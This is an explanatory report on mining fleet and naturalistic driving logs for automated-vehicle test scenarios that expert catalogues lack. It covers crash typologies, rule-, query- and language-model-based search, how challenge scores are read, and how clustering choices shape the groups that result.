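# Mining fleet logs for driving scenarios that expert catalogues lack

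## What is a scenario catalogue, and what can be missing from it?

A scenario catalogue is a list of traffic situations that developers and regulators use to test automated vehicles, such as a car cutting in, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or the vehicle ahead stopping. Engineers test each situation in simulation, on a proving ground or on the road to check whether the vehicle copes. Most existing lists are expert catalogues, which people wrote from crash statistics, traffic rules and engineering judgement. Test vehicles, robotaxis and customers' cars now also record a great deal of driving in fleet logs, which contain sensor data, software outputs and the vehicle's motion. Engineers can derive a mined catalogue from these logs, with the aim of finding situations that nobody thought to write down.

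### Why mileage is not enough

Serious crashes are so rare that driving a vehicle a long way and counting its crashes is not a good way to show that it is safe. The United States has a little more than one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls below 5% only when rn reaches about 3. A company that wants to show a rate under one per 100 million miles therefore needs some 300 million miles without a death. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the software changes.

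Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, judged validation by distance driven economically unacceptable for vehicles that drive without constant supervision. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, call this difficulty the "approval trap". A large robotaxi fleet can cover the required distances once it is in service, but by then the decision to release it has already been made.

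Engineers who test by scenario pick difficult moments and run them many times with variations, rather than relying on distance driven. Developers also test by driving many miles on public roads, because a vehicle there can meet a situation that nobody thought of in advance.

### From a category to a case with numbers

"Scenario" has had many meanings in this field. This report uses the definitions in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2020). A scenario is a quantitative description of one stretch of driving, from the first relevant event to the last. It covers the ego vehicle (the one from whose viewpoint the situation matters), the fixed surroundings, the other road users and what each of them does. An event is an instant, such as the moment a driver starts to brake. A scenario category describes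 the same things in words. A category includes many scenarios, and a scenario may belong to several categories. For example, a cut-in during heavy rain belongs to both "cut-in" and "heavy rain". According to the paper, "relevant" is subjective, and whoever composes the scenario decides what belongs in it.

The companion paper *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) defines a "cut-in" as a highway scenario in which the ego vehicle follows its lane while another vehicle changes lane, to the left or right, and becomes the vehicle directly ahead. This choice of definition excludes cut-ins on city streets and those that happen while the ego vehicle is itself changing lanes.

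Menzel and colleagues describe how engineers turn such words into a test. Engineers start with a functional scenario, a verbal description that corresponds roughly to a scenario category. They turn its terms into parameters with ranges, which gives a logical scenario, and then pick one value for each parameter, which gives a concrete scenario. From here on, *scenario* without an adjective means a concrete scenario. The figures below are illustrative.

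| Parameter of the cut-in | Range | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 22–36 m/s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the other vehicle | 15–36 m/s | 25 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap when it crosses the lane line | 5–60 m | 20 m | 10 m |
| Braking the ego vehicle needs | | 0.7 m/s² | 10 m/s² |

The last row assumes that the ego vehicle starts to brake half a second after the other car crosses the line. In the mild case, it is closing at 5 m/s with 17.5 m left after the delay, so it must brake at 5²/(2 × 17.5), or about 0.7 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. In the severe case, it is closing at 10 m/s with 5 m left and must brake at 10²/(2 × 5), or 10 m/s², about the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a test case as a concrete scenario with pass and fail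 criteria added. Both cases here are cut-ins, and because the parameter ranges are continuous, that single category yields any number of test cases.

### How experts build their lists

One way to build a catalogue is to start from crashes. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007), written at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, used the 2004 General Estimates System, a national sample of police crash reports. The sample represented about 5,942,000 crashes involving at least one light vehicle. The report sorts these into 37 types, the last of them "other". The first 36 describe the vehicles' movements and the critical event just before the crash, such as "lead vehicle stopped", "running red light" and "left turn across path from opposite directions at signalized junctions".

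The analysts wrote coding rules for 46 candidate scenarios and applied them in a fixed order, with causes such as loss of control and running a red light near the top. They assigned each crash to the first scenario it matched, so that none counted twice. A car that skids and hits the one in front counts as a loss of control, not a rear-end collision, because a device that prevents skids helps whether or not the car hits another. They then ranked the types by frequency, economic cost and years of healthy life lost. "Lead vehicle stopped" was the most frequent, with 975,000 crashes, while loss of control without a prior manoeuvre cost the most, at $15.8 billion.

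Without the "other" category, the list accounts for 99.4% of the crashes. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) presents a new list of 36 scenario types in nine groups. The groups account for 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported crashes.

These high figures measure coverage, the share of a stated set that the categories account for. Here, that set consists of crashes that human drivers had and police recorded. Situations that people handle without effort don't appear in the data, even if a machine would fail in them. Broad categories also raise the percentage, since a type with 975,000 crashes includes a wide variety of events.

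An older General Motors list of 44 entries includes detail that the 37 broad types leave out. One entry, "Wave to Go", describes a driver who stops and waves another car out of a driveway, into the path of a third driver who does not know about the wave. The 37 types have no entry for this; the nearest is a vehicle turning at a junction without signals. General Motors also kept an entry titled "New", for crashes that might not have happened without some new safety technology. Its analysts had no data for it yet, but they recognized that technology would change the list.

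Researchers have nonetheless applied crash types to automated driving. Yanagisawa, Najm and Rau, in *Preliminary Estimates of Target Crash Populations for Concept Automated Vehicle Functions*, matched planned automated functions to pre-crash types, locations and speeds to estimate how many crashes the functions might address. The typology is sound for estimating which human crashes a machine could prevent, but identifying the new crashes it might cause is a separate problem. ISO's technical report on such schemes, *Road vehicles — Pre-crash classification systems* (2025), excludes test scenarios for automated driving from its scope.

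The other method starts from a vocabulary. PEGASUS, a German research project on highway automation, described the traffic environment in layers, and Scholtes and colleagues extended the scheme to city streets. Layer 1 covers the road and its permanent signs and markings, layer 2 covers roadside structures such as buildings and guardrails, and layer 3 covers temporary changes such as roadworks. Layer 4 covers moving and movable objects, including parked cars and pedestrians. Layer 5 covers weather and light, and layer 6 covers digital information, including the current state of a traffic light. The sorting is exact enough that a tree belongs to layer 2 as vegetation while it stands beside the road, to layer 4 as a dynamic object while it falls, and to layer 3 as a temporary modification once it lies across the lane.

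Experts build categories by combining elements from the layers. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) turns the six layers into an ontology, a machine-readable set of classes and relations. Unlike a crash-based list, such a vocabulary can describe situations that have never led to a crash, but it doesn't show which of its many combinations matter.

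Scholtes and colleagues also deliberately kept their layer model independent of any driving system, so they excluded goals and expected behaviour and left machine perception to future work. Layer 5 covers low sun, but no layer records that a particular camera fails in it. Menzel and colleagues, who helped originate these methods, say in a footnote that they think it is impossible to generate a complete set of requirements for higher levels of automation.

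### Known, unknown and hazardous

The international standard ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. Its central term is "triggering condition", which means a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a potentially dangerous reaction by the system. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) gives glare as an example. Because of a weakness in the camera software, which the standard calls a functional insufficiency, glare causes the software to miss the vehicle ahead. If this lasts for a single frame, the tracking software will very likely bridge the gap. If it lasts longer, the car may not brake, but harm follows only if the other vehicle is close.

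ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them, which gives four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3. They can address a known hazardous scenario by improving the system or narrowing its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. They must first find the unknown ones, and mining logs is one way to look for them.

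Whether a scenario is unknown depends on the team, and whether it is hazardous depends on the system, so a software update can move a scenario from one area to another even if the road doesn't change. This matters most for learned systems. Engineers train such a system on many examples, and an algorithm adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs fit. Nobody writes a rule for cut-ins, for example, so engineers can't find a gap by checking a list of rules. Zhang and colleagues list this way of building software as one source of functional insufficiency.

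### Three kinds of gap

When people say that a catalogue lacks a scenario, they may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different remedy.

A catalogue may have no category for a scenario. For example, a lorry might carry a load of traffic lights along a motorway, and a detector might report them as signals to obey. Neither the 37 crash types nor an ordinary list of highway manoeuvres has an entry for this. The six layers can describe both the lorry and the lights, but someone has to think of combining them, either unprompted or after seeing a recording that suggests it.

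A catalogue may include a category for which the data contain no examples, or none from the part of the range that matters. A log with hundreds of mild cut-ins may contain nothing like the severe case above. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish the completeness of the set of categories from the completeness of the scenarios within each one. More driving, better-targeted recording or simulation can fill gaps within a category, and statistical methods can estimate how much remains unseen.

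A category may also exist, with plenty of instances, but combine cases the system handles with cases it does not. Suppose 2% of the cut-ins in a test set involve a low, empty trailer, and the system fails on all of those and no others. Its pass rate for "cut-in" is 98%, and in the report the category will look well tested, with a few scattered failures. Recording more cut-ins does not help unless somebody splits the category, and where to split it depends on the system. Another company's vehicle might handle trailers but fail with motorcycles.

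Which of the three problems a catalogue has depends on how broad its categories are. If a list has an "other" entry, no category is ever missing, and its shortcomings all come from lumping different scenarios together. A very fine list may have hundreds of entries and no recordings for most of them. De Gelder and colleagues describe a balance between generic and specific categories, and suggest hierarchical tags so that users can work at several levels of detail.

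### What the recordings contain

Which of these gaps a search can reveal depends on who made the recording and how.

| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Drone or roadside sensor | Paths and speeds of all vehicles on one stretch, with few blocked views | Other roads, often bad weather, and the view from a car |
| Instrumented car with an ordinary driver | Everyday traffic from a driver's position | Scale, and an automated system to observe |
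| Test or robotaxi fleet | Detailed sensor data beside the software's own outputs | Roads outside the chosen routes and ODD |
| Customer fleet | Many more roads, climates and drivers | Most of the driving, since the cars upload selected moments |

Naturalistic driving data, such as drone footage and the records of ordinary drivers, show how traffic behaves. They can supply a missing instance or suggest a new category, but they cannot by themselves show where a category mixes an automated system's successes with its failures, because no such system was driving. Logs from a test fleet can, because they record the software's output alongside what happened.

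Datasets also differ greatly in scale. The cut-in study by de Gelder and colleagues used four hours of data from one car with three radars and a camera, driven mostly on highways, and the data contained 36 cut-ins. Some vehicles emerged from the car's side blind spots only as they cut in, so even recorded events may be incomplete. Customer fleets cover far more road, but their vehicles save only the situations that onboard rules select, so others are lost however often they occur.

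A category that already has a name is easier to search for, because engineers can use the name as a query. To find something without a name, they need to compare recordings directly, and most use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model assigns to a recording so that similar recordings get similar lists. Software can then measure the distance between any two recordings, group those that are close together and pick out those that are far from all the others.

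However, which scenarios count as similar depends on what the model learned in training. A model trained on vehicle paths may place a cut-in by a loaded car transporter next to one by a white van, because both vehicles moved in the same way. A model trained on camera images may place those two far apart and put the van's cut-in next to a scene of another white van that stayed in its lane.

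## How are scenarios that already have a name found in driving logs?

A driving log contains positions, speeds and images, but it doesn't label any event as a "cut-in". Before software can search for cut-ins, someone has to define which combination of measurements counts as one. Engineers have done this with hand-written rules, database queries and, more recently, ordinary sentences that a language model turns into code.

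### Tags, patterns and a search

De Gelder and colleagues split the work into two steps. In the first, software goes through the log and attaches tags, short descriptions of what each vehicle is doing at each instant, such as "accelerating" or "changing lane left". Sensor noise would trigger a plain acceleration threshold at random, so the software compares the car's current speed with its lowest speed during the previous second. It tags the car as accelerating only if the speed has risen by at least 0.1 m/s in that window and goes on to rise by more than 1 m/s overall. The software detects the car's own lane changes from jumps in the camera's measurements of the distance to the lane lines. When the car crosses the line on its left, that line becomes the one on its right, and the measured distances to both lines change by more than a metre from one sample to the next.

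In the second step, an engineer writes the scenario category as a sequence of tag combinations. The cut-in has two parts:

| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle | Changing lane, left or right | Still changing lane, now the leader |
| Ego vehicle | Following its lane | Following its lane |
| Road | Highway | Highway |

The software then searches the log for matches. All the tags within a part must hold at the same instant, and the second part must directly follow the first. This helps as the catalogue grows, because once the tags "leader" and "changing lane" exist, an engineer can use them to describe an overtaking manoeuvre without new detection code.

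In the team's four hours of recordings, the search returned 36 stretches as cut-ins. Of these, 33 were real and three came from bad lane-line measurements. The search missed three other real cut-ins, so its precision (the share of returned stretches that are right) and its recall (the share of real events that it returned) were both 92%. For a second category, overtaking before a lane change, it found 18 of 19 events with no false alarms. Because the sample has only 36 real cut-ins, the 95% confidence interval for their recall is wide, from about 78% to 98%.

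Three of the four misses came from the car's side blind spots, and in the fourth another vehicle blocked the view. Since the log had no vehicle to match, better patterns would not have helped.

### nuPlan's 73 types

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, used the same idea on a much larger scale for nuPlan, a public dataset for testing planners, the software that chooses a vehicle's path. Staff of Motional, a robotaxi developer, drove 1,282 hours by hand in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A perception system that ran after the drives, and could therefore use later frames to interpret earlier ones, turned the sensor data into tracks of every vehicle and pedestrian. The mining went as follows:

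1. Software computes a large number of "atomic primitives" in a single pass. A primitive is an attribute, such as a vehicle's speed, or a change of state, such as a vehicle being in two lanes at once.
2. An engineer combines several primitives into a query in SQL, the standard database language.
3. The software adds the ten seconds before and after each match.
4. A person checks 100 results for each type. If too few are right, the team tightens the query or drops the type.

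The paper gives the threshold in step 4 as a false positive rate "below 90%", where "false positive rate" is evidently a mistake for "precision". The procedure yielded 73 scenario types, 14 of which the team used to grade planners in a public competition. The definitions rely on hand-chosen thresholds. "Behind long vehicle" means that the ego vehicle is 3 to 10 m behind a vehicle longer than 8 m, and less than 0.5 m to the side of it. "Near multiple vehicles" means that more than six moving vehicles are within 8 m while the ego vehicle drives faster than 6 m/s.

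Step 4 can remove important scenario types from the catalogue, because the query for a situation that is hard to express in primitives may never reach the required precision. The team also left out heavy rain and night driving, which would have degraded the perception system, so none of the 73 types includes examples from those conditions.

The labels that the queries rely on also contain errors. nuPlan infers traffic-light states from the movement of traffic, so if vehicles are passing through a junction along a certain path, it labels the light for that path green. On roughly 1,000 frames that people labelled by hand, this method was right for 68.7% of the visible lights, slightly better than an off-the-shelf camera detector. When a lone driver runs a red light, the method labels that light green, so a query for red-light running, one of the standard crash types, would tend to miss the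 clearest cases.

Karnchanachari and colleagues write that recall is "less relevant" to them. That is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs clean examples of each type but not all of them. However, a query with unknown recall is a bad basis for estimating how often a situation occurs. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 pedestrians waiting to cross and a query returns 400 clips, 380 of them correct. Its precision is 95% and its recall 38%, but the check of 100 examples measures only precision. The 620 missed pedestrians are also unlikely to be a random sample. If they resemble de Gelder's misses, they are the ones the sensors detected poorly, whom a driving system would also be most likely to handle badly.

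### Searching in plain language

Writing SQL or tag patterns for thousands of situations takes expert time. In 2025 Cainan Davidson, Deva Ramanan and Neehar Peri published RefAV, in which a user types a description and a large language model writes the search program. The benchmark has 10,000 descriptions written with planning in mind and 1,000 logs of about 15 seconds each from Argoverse 2, a public dataset recorded in six US cities. The logs total a little over four hours of driving, about as much as de Gelder's test.

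*SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) describes RefAV as giving a language model 28 hand-written functions that test simple facts about the tracks, such as whether a vehicle is turning or has something in front of it. The model combines these into a short Python program. For a description such as "a truck cuts off a car, causing the car to brake abruptly", the program must determine whether this happens in a log, when it starts and ends, and which objects are involved. The model sometimes swaps the two vehicles in a spatial relation or writes code that crashes. Because the program uses only tracks, it can't handle descriptions that depend on what something looks like.

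SMc2f addresses each of these problems. It first uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, to compare the description with short windows of camera images, and keeps the five that match best. It then gives the language model ten similar descriptions with programs known to work, and returns any error message for correction, up to five times. Finally, a separate network scores how well each candidate track fits the description. On the validation logs, this raised the main score from 40.17 for the rerun RefAV baseline to 53.12, and the image filter alone accounted for 8.13 of the 12.95 points gained. If the filter discards a window that contains the scenario, no later stage can recover it.

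The 2026 edition of the Argoverse 2 scenario mining challenge drew several systems of this kind. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), most of them at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describe one in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*. They repaired broken tracks, rewrote the functions to tolerate noise, and added others that use a vision-language model to determine from the pictures what colour an object is, whether something is attached to it, or what a pedestrian is doing. AutoMine also runs each generated program on real logs and gives the language model a summary of the results. If the program returned nothing, or returned cars when the description was about cyclists, the model revises it. In their step-by-step tests, the improved functions raised the main score the most, from 24.04 to 31.46.

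In *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) use models to interpret the images but not to run the search. For each frame, their software builds a scene graph, a network whose nodes are road users and lanes and whose links are relations such as "in the right lane" or "directly in front of". The engineer writes the scenario in linear temporal logic, a formal notation with operators such as "until" and "eventually". For a cut-in from the right, the engineer specifies that a vehicle is in the lane to the right, until it is partly in the ego lane and ahead to the side, until it is directly ahead and close, and that this eventually ends. A program then checks the graphs for the scenario and gives the same answer every time, which generated code does not guarantee.

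Their test case was a school bus stopped with its stop sign extended, a situation that US investigators were examining after a robotaxi passed such a bus. Track data have no field for the sign, so the team used a Gemini model to check each frame for an extended sign and added the result to the graph. None of the 850 Argoverse 2 logs they used contained a stopped bus with its sign out, so they added seven dashcam videos that did. The method found all seven and also reported an extended sign in seven of the 850 original logs.

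### What the scores say about missed instances

The main score in the Argoverse 2 challenge is HOTA-Temporal. AutoMine came third with 36.38 out of 100, and the winner scored 38.50. HOTA is an object-tracking measure that equals √(DetA × AssA) at a given tolerance for position errors. DetA, the detection accuracy, is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct, missed and false detections. AssA, the association accuracy, measures how consistently the system tracks the same object over time. HOTA averages these values over 19 tolerances, and the "Temporal" version counts only the period during which the description holds.

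If a truck takes ten seconds to cut someone off, and a system returns the right truck in exactly the right place for only five of them, DetA and AssA are both 0.5, and so is the score. An average of 36 out of 100 could therefore mean that a system finds about a third of nearly every event, or that it finds a third of the events perfectly and misses the rest. The difference matters for filling a catalogue, because a partial match still leads an engineer to the right clip.

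Timestamp balanced accuracy, on which AutoMine came first with 77.21, measures more directly whether a system finds a scenario. It depends only on whether the system correctly identifies the frames that contain anything matching the description. It averages the share of matching frames that the system flagged and the share of non-matching frames that it left unflagged, so a system that flags everything, or nothing, scores 50. Cao and colleagues do not publish the two shares separately, but they must add up to 154.42 and neither can exceed 100, so AutoMine missed at most 46% of the matching frames. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the non-matching frames, it missed about 41% of the matching ones.

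Balanced accuracy can be high even when a method misses many logs or flags many wrongly. In Ramdhan's results for cut-ins from the right, with track and map data added to the graphs, balanced accuracy over whole logs was 0.901. The method correctly left 99.9% of the logs without a cut-in unflagged, but it found only 80.3% of the logs with one. In the school bus result, balanced accuracy was 0.996, but half of the flagged logs were wrong.

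There are two further reasons to think these numbers are optimistic. First, the challenge's scoring program tries ten confidence thresholds for each description and keeps the one that gives the best result against the known answer, which an engineer searching unlabelled logs can't do. Second, Ramdhan and colleagues had no independent labels, so they scored their method against a second set of rules written over Argoverse 2's track annotations, and checked a sample of those by hand. Their recall of 0.781 on individual cut-ins therefore measures agreement with the second set of rules, and a cut-in that both overlook doesn't count as a miss.

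Scores from different papers are not directly comparable either. Chen and Greer report 40.17 for their RefAV baseline, while Cao and colleagues report 21.32 for a plain one-prompt baseline. Both baselines used Gemini 2.5 Pro and were scored on the validation set of the same dataset, with tracks from the same source. The two teams probably used different versions of the descriptions or the scoring, so SMc2f's 53.12 is not evidence that it beats AutoMine.

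### How Waymo assembled its rare clips

Argoverse 2 is small enough for people to label, but fleet logs are too large for that. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a rare published account of mining at fleet scale. It describes 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, collected to test end-to-end systems, in which a single model turns camera images into a driving path. The clips fall into 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, debris, special vehicles, "spotlight" and "others".

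Much of the search used rules applied to automatic labels for objects, tracks and maps, and Google's Gemini models searched for scenarios the rules could not express. The criteria range from ordinary ones, such as merging on a freeway, to quite specific ones, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or uniformed people directing traffic.

In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then reviewed these and kept 30%, or 0.03% of the original distance. At an assumed average speed of 25 mph, the search cut about 46 million clips to about 50,000, few enough for a team to review. Waymo accepted a precision of 30% because people removed the false matches afterwards, whereas nuPlan's queries had to return almost none without that review.

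Xu and colleagues describe the result as scenarios that occur with a frequency below 0.03%, but this figure is the share of mileage that passed both filters. They did not review the 99.9% that the search discarded, so they have no estimate of what the rules missed, and the true share of difficult driving could be higher. Checking would mean reviewing many clips. If overlooked cases were as common as the retained ones, a random sample of 10,000 discarded clips would contain about three of them.

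Two of the categories are meant for scenarios that the other nine leave out. Xu and colleagues describe "spotlight" in one place as manually selected scenarios and in another as the results of Gemini searches for certain unusual objects. Perhaps people chose from what Gemini returned. "Others" holds clips that fit no other category, like the "other" entry in the US list of crash types, and is the only category without stated mining criteria.

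### Whether open-ended queries escape the limit

Test engineers can query logs for a named scenario to find more instances of it and to see which conditions have few or none. Ramdhan and colleagues broke down the 55 cut-ins from the right that their method extracted. Most were in sunny or cloudy weather, seven were on wet roads, and none were in rain or snow. The vehicle cutting in braked harder than 3 m/s² in only three of them. Test planners can use these gaps to decide what to record or simulate next.

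Queries like these don't reliably find scenarios that have no name. If the lorry loaded with traffic lights from the earlier example drove a few metres ahead of a nuPlan car, the query for "behind long vehicle" would return it along with every bus and removal van. The recording would be in the catalogue, but nobody would notice the new scenario unless the lorry was among the 100 examples that somebody looked at. To search for it deliberately, an engineer would first have to think of lorries carrying traffic lights, which is the category missing from the list.

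Language queries have loosened this limit. Users of RefAV or AutoMine no longer depend on a fixed list of types, and vision-language functions let them search for things that no detector has a class for. A broad query can also find things its writer never imagined. "A truck with an unusual load" would probably return the traffic lights along with ladders, boats and wind-turbine blades. WOD-E2E's search for debris is similarly broad, covering any object that could damage the car.

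I think the reply is about half right. A broad query does find members of its class that nobody foresaw, but somebody still chose the class. "Unusual load" would not return a driver who waves another car into danger, because the scene contains no load. Wider queries also return more scenes of no interest, so the work shifts from writing queries to sorting results. AutoMine's developers had a language model cluster all the challenge descriptions to see which functions were missing, then revised and wrote the functions by hand. This extended the search only to scenarios that people had already described. The idea for a new kind of scenario has to come from somewhere else, for example from an agent that writes queries based on a driving system's own failures.

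Rarity scores don't need a query for each situation. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the front-camera images of each test clip and asked for a rarity score from 0 to 100. The top tenth of WOD-E2E averaged about 93, and the dataset scored well above the others they compared. Scoring raw logs this way could in principle find the lorry with the traffic lights without a query for it. But Xu and colleagues used the scores only to compare finished datasets, so how much this kind of mining would miss is unknown. If it flagged just 1% of the 46 million clips in the trial, people would have 460,000 to watch.

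Like a query, the score also depends on a prior decision about what counts as rare, because the prompt defines four tiers of rarity based on complexity, risk and long-tail factors. The model rates how unusual a scene looks, which need not match how rarely the fleet encounters it or how badly a given driving system handles it. A white trailer against a bright sky might score low even though a camera-based system could fail to detect it.

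## Can clustering produce scenario types that no expert listed?

Clustering software groups recordings by similarity, without a query or a prior definition of what is rare. People then look at the groups, and any group that matches nothing in the expert catalogue is a candidate for a new category.

Ries argues for working in this order in *Fahrsequenz-Clustering zur datenbasierten Szenarienanalyse für die Validierung urbaner automatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, a 2024 doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Ries reasons that any list of manoeuvres is a model of traffic, and so contains only what its author thought relevant. The thesis gives the example of an emergency vehicle with its blue lights on. On a German motorway drivers must form a rescue lane, which a rule can describe. In a city they improvise and break traffic rules, for instance by driving onto the pavement.

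To find candidate categories in a log, engineers cut the recording into segments, describe each segment in numbers, define a distance between descriptions, group the segments with an algorithm, inspect the groups and name them. Their choices at every step limit which categories they can find.

### Where a segment begins and ends

*Logical Scenario Derivation by Clustering Dynamic-Length-Segments Extracted from Real-World-Driving-Data* (Langner, Grolig and colleagues, 2019) divides logs into segments of varying length, because the simplest method, cutting at equal lengths, can split a bend. Each half then shares a segment with some straight road, and neither segment resembles a whole bend. The team was testing a predictive cruise control, which sets the car's speed according to the bends, slopes and speed limits ahead, so they started a new segment whenever one of four signals changed: the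 street type, the speed limit, the urban, rural or motorway classification, or the "curviness" (degrees the road turns per metre). They also described each segment by its slope and average speed, but a change in either did not start a new segment.

One reason for using data was that experts cannot think of every scenario. But experts chose the four signals whose changes start a new segment, and they chose them for this one system. If another car cuts in on a straight road, none of the four changes, so no new segment starts. The cut-in appears at most as one more braking manoeuvre in the description of a long straight.

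Kerber, Wagner and colleagues, in *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving* (2020), divided recordings by manoeuvre instead. They used highD, a set of drone recordings of 110,516 vehicles on German motorways, and took each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. Each segment runs from the start of the first lane change near the ego vehicle to the end of the last one that overlaps it, so that it contains both cause and effect. This produced 46,681 segments, but none for about 60% of the vehicles, because nobody near them changed lane. The method would therefore discard a hard stop with no lane change nearby, although the team presents the restriction to lane changes as a first step.

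Junctions need another rule for selecting encounters. In *Toward Unsupervised Test Scenario Extraction for Automated Driving Systems*, Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2022) used drone recordings of four junctions without traffic lights in Aachen. They kept an encounter only if the paths of a car and another road user came within a metre of each other, no more than three seconds apart. At Bendplatz, one of the junctions, about 14% of the vehicles, 15% of the cyclists and 4% of the pedestrians met this rule.

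The most recent of these studies is *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering* (Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with Audi. It starts a segment when the ego vehicle's behaviour changes, for example from keeping its lane to changing lane. The team marked 119 such changes by hand in the paths of 100 highD vehicles and compared ways of finding them. Hand-written thresholds found 109 and raised 38 false alarms. Clustering, which cut each drive into short snippets and declared a change whenever two consecutive snippets fell into different groups, found 86 and raised 199 false alarms. Expert rules were clearly better on this motorway data, where most cars hold a nearly constant speed.

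A rule based on the ego driver's reactions also overlooks events that the driver does not react to. If a driver fails to notice a pedestrian and narrowly misses them at constant speed, the driver's behaviour never changes, so the rule extracts no segment.

### What counts as similar

To cluster the segments, software has to calculate how far apart any two of them are. Langner and colleagues described each segment by ten values, such as its length, curviness, slope and number of traffic lights. Entering these values takes judgement. If an engineer records a motorway without a speed limit as 0 km/h, it is 130 km/h away from a motorway with a limit of 130, but only 30 away from a village street with a limit of 30. The team entered 210, the highest speed their system supports, which puts the motorway without a limit 80 away from the other motorway and 180 away from the village street.

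Kerber and colleagues compare recordings by the surrounding traffic rather than the road. They divide the space around the ego vehicle into eight slots, which lie ahead and behind in its own lane and each neighbouring lane, and directly alongside on both sides. If a slot contains a car in both recordings, they take the difference between the two cars' positions along the road and divide it by 95 m, the length of the longest slot. A slot that is empty in both recordings counts as 0, and a slot with a car in only one counts as 1.5, because an added or missing car changes the structure of the scene. The distance between two recordings is the sum over the slots, averaged over the duration of the shorter recording. They compare only recordings from the same place with the same number of vehicles.

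A small invented example shows how much such numbers matter. In each of five segments, the ego vehicle drives steadily in the middle lane of a motorway, with one car ahead and another 45 m behind in a neighbouring lane.

| Segment | Speed of all three cars | Gap to the car ahead | Lane of the car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m/s | 20 m | Left |
| B | 30 m/s | 80 m | Left |
| C | 30 m/s | 20 m | Right |
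| D | 30 m/s | 80 m | Right |
| E | 5 m/s | 20 m | Left |

Under Kerber's distance, A and B are 60/95, or 0.63, apart. A and C are 3.0 apart, because two slots contain a car in only one of the recordings. A and E are 0 apart, because speed doesn't enter the calculation. The algorithm merges the closest segments first and measures the distance between two groups by their most distant members. If it stops when two groups remain, the result depends on the distance:

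| Distance | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Eight slots, 1.5 for a car in only one recording | A, B, E | C, D |
| The same, with 0.2 instead of 1.5 | A, C, E | B, D |
| With 0.2, plus the difference in speed divided by 25 m/s | A, B, C, D | E |

The first distance sorts the segments by which side the third car is on, which hardly matters to a driver who stays in lane. The second sorts them by the gap ahead, and the third separates a traffic jam from flowing traffic. At 30 m/s a car covers a 20 m gap in two-thirds of a second, which is dangerous, while at 5 m/s it takes four seconds. A and C, the group a safety engineer would probably want, appear together only with the third distance, and only if the algorithm stops at three groups. The recordings give no reason to prefer one of these distances over the others. Kerber and colleagues acknowledge that their distance ignores the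 ego vehicle's own motion and plan to improve it.

Other similarity measures also depend on judgement, but at a different step. Weber and colleagues represent each encounter as a single top-down grid of the positions, speeds and accelerations of the road users around the ego vehicle. They take the speeds from the moment when one of the two parties turns fastest. This suits junctions, where turning is usually the most important movement, but if both parties drive straight on, small steering corrections determine which moment the grid shows.

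According to Roßberg and colleagues, Ries and others published a method in 2021 that first sorted recordings by their road users and manoeuvres. So even this early attempt to group whole driving sequences began with a manoeuvre list. The method then compared the sorted recordings by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time until two movements match as well as possible. Because of this stretching, an abrupt lane change and a leisurely one along the same path look nearly alike if the comparison uses positions alone.

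Ries also describes work by Hauer and colleagues, who tried to cluster motorway driving with as few human assumptions as possible, since each one can introduce an error. They, too, had to divide the area around the car into regions and decide how to compare the paths in each.

### How many groups

A clustering algorithm will divide any data into groups, even if the data have no real structure. Its users decide how many groups it produces, and the four teams chose that number in different ways.

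| Study | Number of groups | How the team settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Langner and colleagues | 24 | Tried every number from 1 to 30 and looked for the point after which more groups brought little improvement |
| Kerber and colleagues | Not fixed in advance | Cut the tree of merges at its widest gap, then lowered the cut until each group looked uniform |
| Weber and colleagues | Between 5 and 41 | Measured agreement with labels from hand-written rules |
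| Roßberg and colleagues | 64 | Chose the number before training |

Kerber's method yields more groups as traffic gets denser. For scenarios with three vehicles, the average group held 1.89% of the scenarios, which implies about 53 groups. For scenarios with five, it held 0.72%, which implies about 139. Since the average segment in the dataset contained 6.5 vehicles, a catalogue built this way for a single stretch of motorway could have hundreds of entries, and a person would have to look at each one.

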